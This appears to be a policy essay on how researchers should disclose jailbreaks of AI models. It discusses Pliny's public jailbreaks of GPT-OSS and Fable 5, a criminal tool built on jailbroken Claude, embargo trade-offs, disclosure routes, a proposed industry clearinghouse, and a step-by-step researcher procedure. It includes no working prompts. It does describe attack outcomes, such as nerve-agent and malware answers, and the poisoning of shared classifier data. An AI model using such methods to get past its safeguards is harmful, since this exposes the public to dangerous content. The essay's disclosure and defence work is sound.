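The jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator usually publishes jailbreaks immediately. In August 2025, Pliny announced on X that they had jailbroken GPT-OSS, OpenAI's new open-weight models, and listed drugs, a nerve agent and malware among the results. OpenAI was running a $500,000 red-teaming challenge for those models at the time, but Pliny did not submit the findings privately, as Dataconomy (2025) noted. A private report could have helped OpenAI with its next model, but it could not have fixed the copies people had already downloaded.

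Pliny did much the same with Fable 5 in June 2026. Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that others contained general information that was already public, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic has not confirmed that the internal instructions Pliny posted are genuine.

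Readers of the posts could not easily tell who was right, because screenshots do not prove which model wrote an answer and Anthropic was not a neutral judge. A coordinator with the full prompts could have run them on Fable 5 and had an expert read the answers before anyone made a public claim.

Pliny, who usually publishes jailbreaks, reportedly withheld a technique in July 2026 that was said to work on all leading models. It is unclear whether Pliny told any vendors about it, or whether any have since blocked it. Keeping such a technique secret prevents others from copying it. But if the vendors don't know about it, they cannot block it, and anyone who discovers it independently can use it.

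### Publish at once or wait?

People who publish immediately reasonably object that vendors can ignore a private report and leave the researcher waiting months for nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who favour an embargo, acknowledge that some frustrated researchers will publish to force a quick fix. They point to an independent researcher who recently made six Microsoft vulnerabilities public, and see that as a warning to vendors that threaten researchers or break promises to them.

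Publicity gets vendors' attention, but it has often produced only a narrow fix or none. In 2023 it led them to block particular strings. Futurism later described tests at Ben-Gurion University in which a technique discovered more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading chatbots. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was also vulnerable to a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous version. Publishing a method exposes the public to it immediately, and vendors may not respond.

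The public should know how weak the safeguards are, especially customers choosing a model and officials deciding whether to regulate it. A finder can tell them without publishing the working prompt, by naming the companies whose models the jailbreak works on and the subjects it works in. The announcement is less convincing without the prompt, which is a good reason to have an independent organisation confirm it.

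The argument that publication adds little danger is probably correct when the jailbroken answers are already on the first page of a search engine. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 supports it in Pliny's case, since publishing answers that contain only public information gives an attacker nothing new. The argument is much less convincing for hacking, because criminals who can sell access to a jailbreak have a financial reason to read published ones. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models.

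Trim's tool also shows that some criminals already have jailbreaks, which weakens the case for waiting. Suppose all four supermarkets run their assistants on their own computers and would fix the bedtime-story jailbreak 2, 5, 10 and 30 days after a public announcement. Suppose also that a private report would make them take twice as long. The two choices then compare like this:

- If the finder publishes at once, the jailbreak works for a total of 47 supermarket-days, and anyone who reads the news can use it.
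- If the finder waits 60 days, it works for a total of 94 supermarket-days, but only people who found it independently can use it. All four have fixed it by the time the finder publishes.

If everyone who knows the jailbreak uses it equally often, an embargo does less harm than immediate publication as long as the number of people who know it during the embargo is less than half the number who would know it after immediate publication. The number will probably stay below that threshold for a new and complicated technique, but it may not for one that already circulates in private forums. In that case, a short embargo or none makes more sense.

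The embargo must also get vendors to act. In the CERT/CC case, most of the vendors had 50 days, and the public record contains one statement from them. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, generally gives developers advance notice of a severe jailbreak if they could feasibly fix it. It counts universal jailbreaks and the most serious ones involving hacking or biology as severe. For most other unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or hate speech, it decides case by case, because publicity may help people choose safer products without helping attackers much.

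Deciding case by case whether to delay publication seems better than always publishing or always waiting. An embargo is most useful for a dangerous technique that few people know and that vendors can block. It needs a fixed end date, because otherwise a vendor could keep the finding secret by doing nothing.

### The available routes

A finder can write to each vendor separately, which gives the finder the most control but takes the most work and means negotiating the dates. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts to get findings to the right teams. FAR.AI tests models for several developers, yet even its reports get an uneven response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the companies listen but dispute severity, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

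Vendors can also tell each other about a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement between companies on March 28, 2025 and published a progress update in February 2026. An outside researcher would have to ask a member to pass a report on, and might never learn whether it did. The six companies named in the Forum's announcements do not include DeepSeek, Mistral or the developer of Grok, although the Inception jailbreak worked on all three companies' models. Warnings may therefore reach the vendors with the most safeguards staff soonest, and miss some vendors that need them more.

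CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of ordinary software flaws since 1988, offers a route that does not depend on any vendor's goodwill. No single vendor can keep a finding reported there secret indefinitely. But CERT/CC cannot force vendors to reply or fix anything, and its 2025 note shows that readers may learn little about whether the fixes worked. Because it is used to software flaws, it would also need outside experts to judge a model's answer about biology.

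FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, makes this route easier to use. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon built the open-source tool, which sends reports of AI flaws straight into CERT/CC's process. Someone who would otherwise have to write to a dozen companies could in principle submit one report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the project as early-stage, and it still depends on AI developers choosing to take part.

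Government could take on some of this work. During the Fable 5 suspension, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. The agencies would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variations, test them on models from across the industry, assess the risk and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

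Officials could test many companies' models under the same conditions, which few independent researchers can afford to do. But CNAS would let the government decide whether to authorise publication, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the finder to be free to publish when the embargo ends. Some researchers might also hesitate to send a report to the government after it had taken a model off the market because of an earlier one. A US agency has little influence over DeepSeek or Mistral.

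### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's long-term answer is an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would have four functions:

- It would take in reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they were and having them sign a limited NDA.
- It would grade every report by one standard, written with input from all the leading developers, and have specialists check the answers from the most serious jailbreaks.
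- It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set an embargo, and help developers share defences, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
- It would pay finders from a fund supplied by the developers, help them publish with credit after the embargo, and release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

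CERT/CC already does much of the third job. The clearinghouse would add expert grading and payment, and its statistics could put pressure on slow vendors without revealing any prompts. For example, customers could see that one company took four days to fix a serious jailbreak and another took four months.

The proposal carries two risks that it does not discuss in much detail. An organisation that stored working jailbreaks for every leading model would be a target for thieves, and a single break-in could expose any that vendors had not yet fixed. Anyone who slipped malicious examples into its shared training data could also weaken several companies' classifiers at once, using the kind of poisoning that Huang and colleagues demonstrated. Strict access controls and checks on the data would reduce both risks but slow the work.

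Funding could also create a conflict of interest, because developers would pay for the organisation that graded their products. They would need to commit funds several years in advance so that none could withdraw money after an unwelcome result. Identity checks are sensible for people handling biological jailbreaks, but they might put off someone like Pliny, who works under a pseudonym. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports without paying for them, as long as it did not show the sender anyone else's findings.

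Nobody has yet built the full organisation. CERT/CC with FLARE-AI is the closest substitute, and it makes sense to find out how well that works for jailbreaks before creating a new institution.

### Whether an NDA lets the finder warn other vendors

Researchers who have signed an NDA for one of the biological bounties may not be free to warn another vendor. Anthropic bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks "outside of the Program without express consent", and a competitor is outside the programme. OpenAI's terms are just as broad. Read literally, both companies' rules forbid warning another vendor without consent from the company running the bounty, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous.

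This can leave other companies exposed. A participant might find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, notice that it also works on Gemini, and be unable to tell Google. OpenAI could pass it on through the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but the participant may have no way to make it do so or find out whether it has. The companies could solve this by adding a sentence to the contract that permits confidential reports to other affected vendors. This would not make the technique public, and Anthropic's open programme for hacking jailbreaks already allows such reports.

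### A procedure for researchers

The steps below combine ordinary coordinated disclosure with what the cases above suggest. "Settled" means people on most sides of the argument already accept the step, and "disputed" means they do not.

1. **Limit the testing (settled).** Use your own accounts, do not touch other people's data, and stop once a few dozen attempts have shown that the jailbreak is reliable. Further attempts add little evidence and look more like an attack to the vendor's monitoring. Check first whether the vendor offers a safe harbour that covers jailbreaks.

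2. **Avoid collecting dangerous answers (settled).** Use questions that the model refuses but whose answers would do little harm. If a dangerous answer appears anyway, stop the model and redact the answer before sending it to anyone. Harmless questions may not trigger a vendor's strongest classifiers, so the report should state which subjects you tested and avoid claiming more.

3. **Check which models the jailbreak affects (disputed).** A few harmless questions to each model would give vendors better evidence. But each test may break another company's terms of service and cost you another account. Transluce's policy allows it to warn developers whose systems it reasonably believes a flaw may affect, so it is also acceptable to report a suspicion and let the vendor run the test.

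4. **Choose a route before signing anything (disputed).** A private bounty may pay up to $50,000, but its NDA can stop you from warning anyone else. Before you apply, ask in writing whether you may tell other vendors and governments. If the answer is no and the jailbreak seems to work widely, CERT/CC or direct reports are probably better for the public, though neither is likely to pay you. Critics think vendors should not force researchers to make this choice, whereas the companies treat secrecy as a condition of payment.

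5. **Notify the vendors together (settled, with exceptions).** Send the reports on the same day and tell each vendor who else has received one, so that nobody announces a fix too early. CERT/CC's notices in 2025 went out over 33 days, which gave some companies much less time than others. Transluce reserves the right to give no advance notice to a developer that retaliates against researchers or offers no reasonable safe harbour. People also disagree about whether to tell governments at this stage.

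6. **Set one date for publication (settled, but the length is disputed).** CERT/CC normally allows 45 days for software flaws. Transluce generally allows no more than 60 unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a real effort. Longpre and colleagues suggested 90. A jailbreak already in criminal use calls for a shorter period. Extend the date for all the vendors or for none, because the first publication will alert everyone.

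7. **Decide what to withhold (partly settled).** Nearly everyone agrees that dangerous answers should stay private. Whether to publish the prompt after a fix is disputed, since small changes may make it work again. Keep a few working variations back from the vendors as well, as Transluce sometimes does, and use them to test whether the fix covers the technique or only the examples in the report. A public account can then name the affected models, the subjects and the dates, and describe how well each fix worked.

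8. **Plan for silence (settled for software, disputed for jailbreaks).** Send a reminder after a week or two, and ask CERT/CC to try if that fails. When the date arrives, publish a general account that names the vendors that did not respond. In software, finders often publish technical details at this point to protect users, who can then change their settings or stop using the product. Users of a jailbroken model have no such way to protect the people an attacker might harm, so the case for releasing the prompt is much weaker.

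9. **Treat open-weight models separately (disputed).** Tell the developer and also the large companies that host the model, because they can add classifiers to their own services. Don't expect a complete fix. Transluce may withhold details indefinitely when nobody can feasibly patch the flaw and the details would mainly help attackers. The objection is that businesses building products on the model need to know about its weaknesses. A warning that the safeguards fail in a particular subject gives them most of what they need, and those that need the prompt for testing can ask for it privately. If the same prompt also works on companies' hosted models, withhold it until they have blocked it, even if the open model's developer is happy for you to publish.
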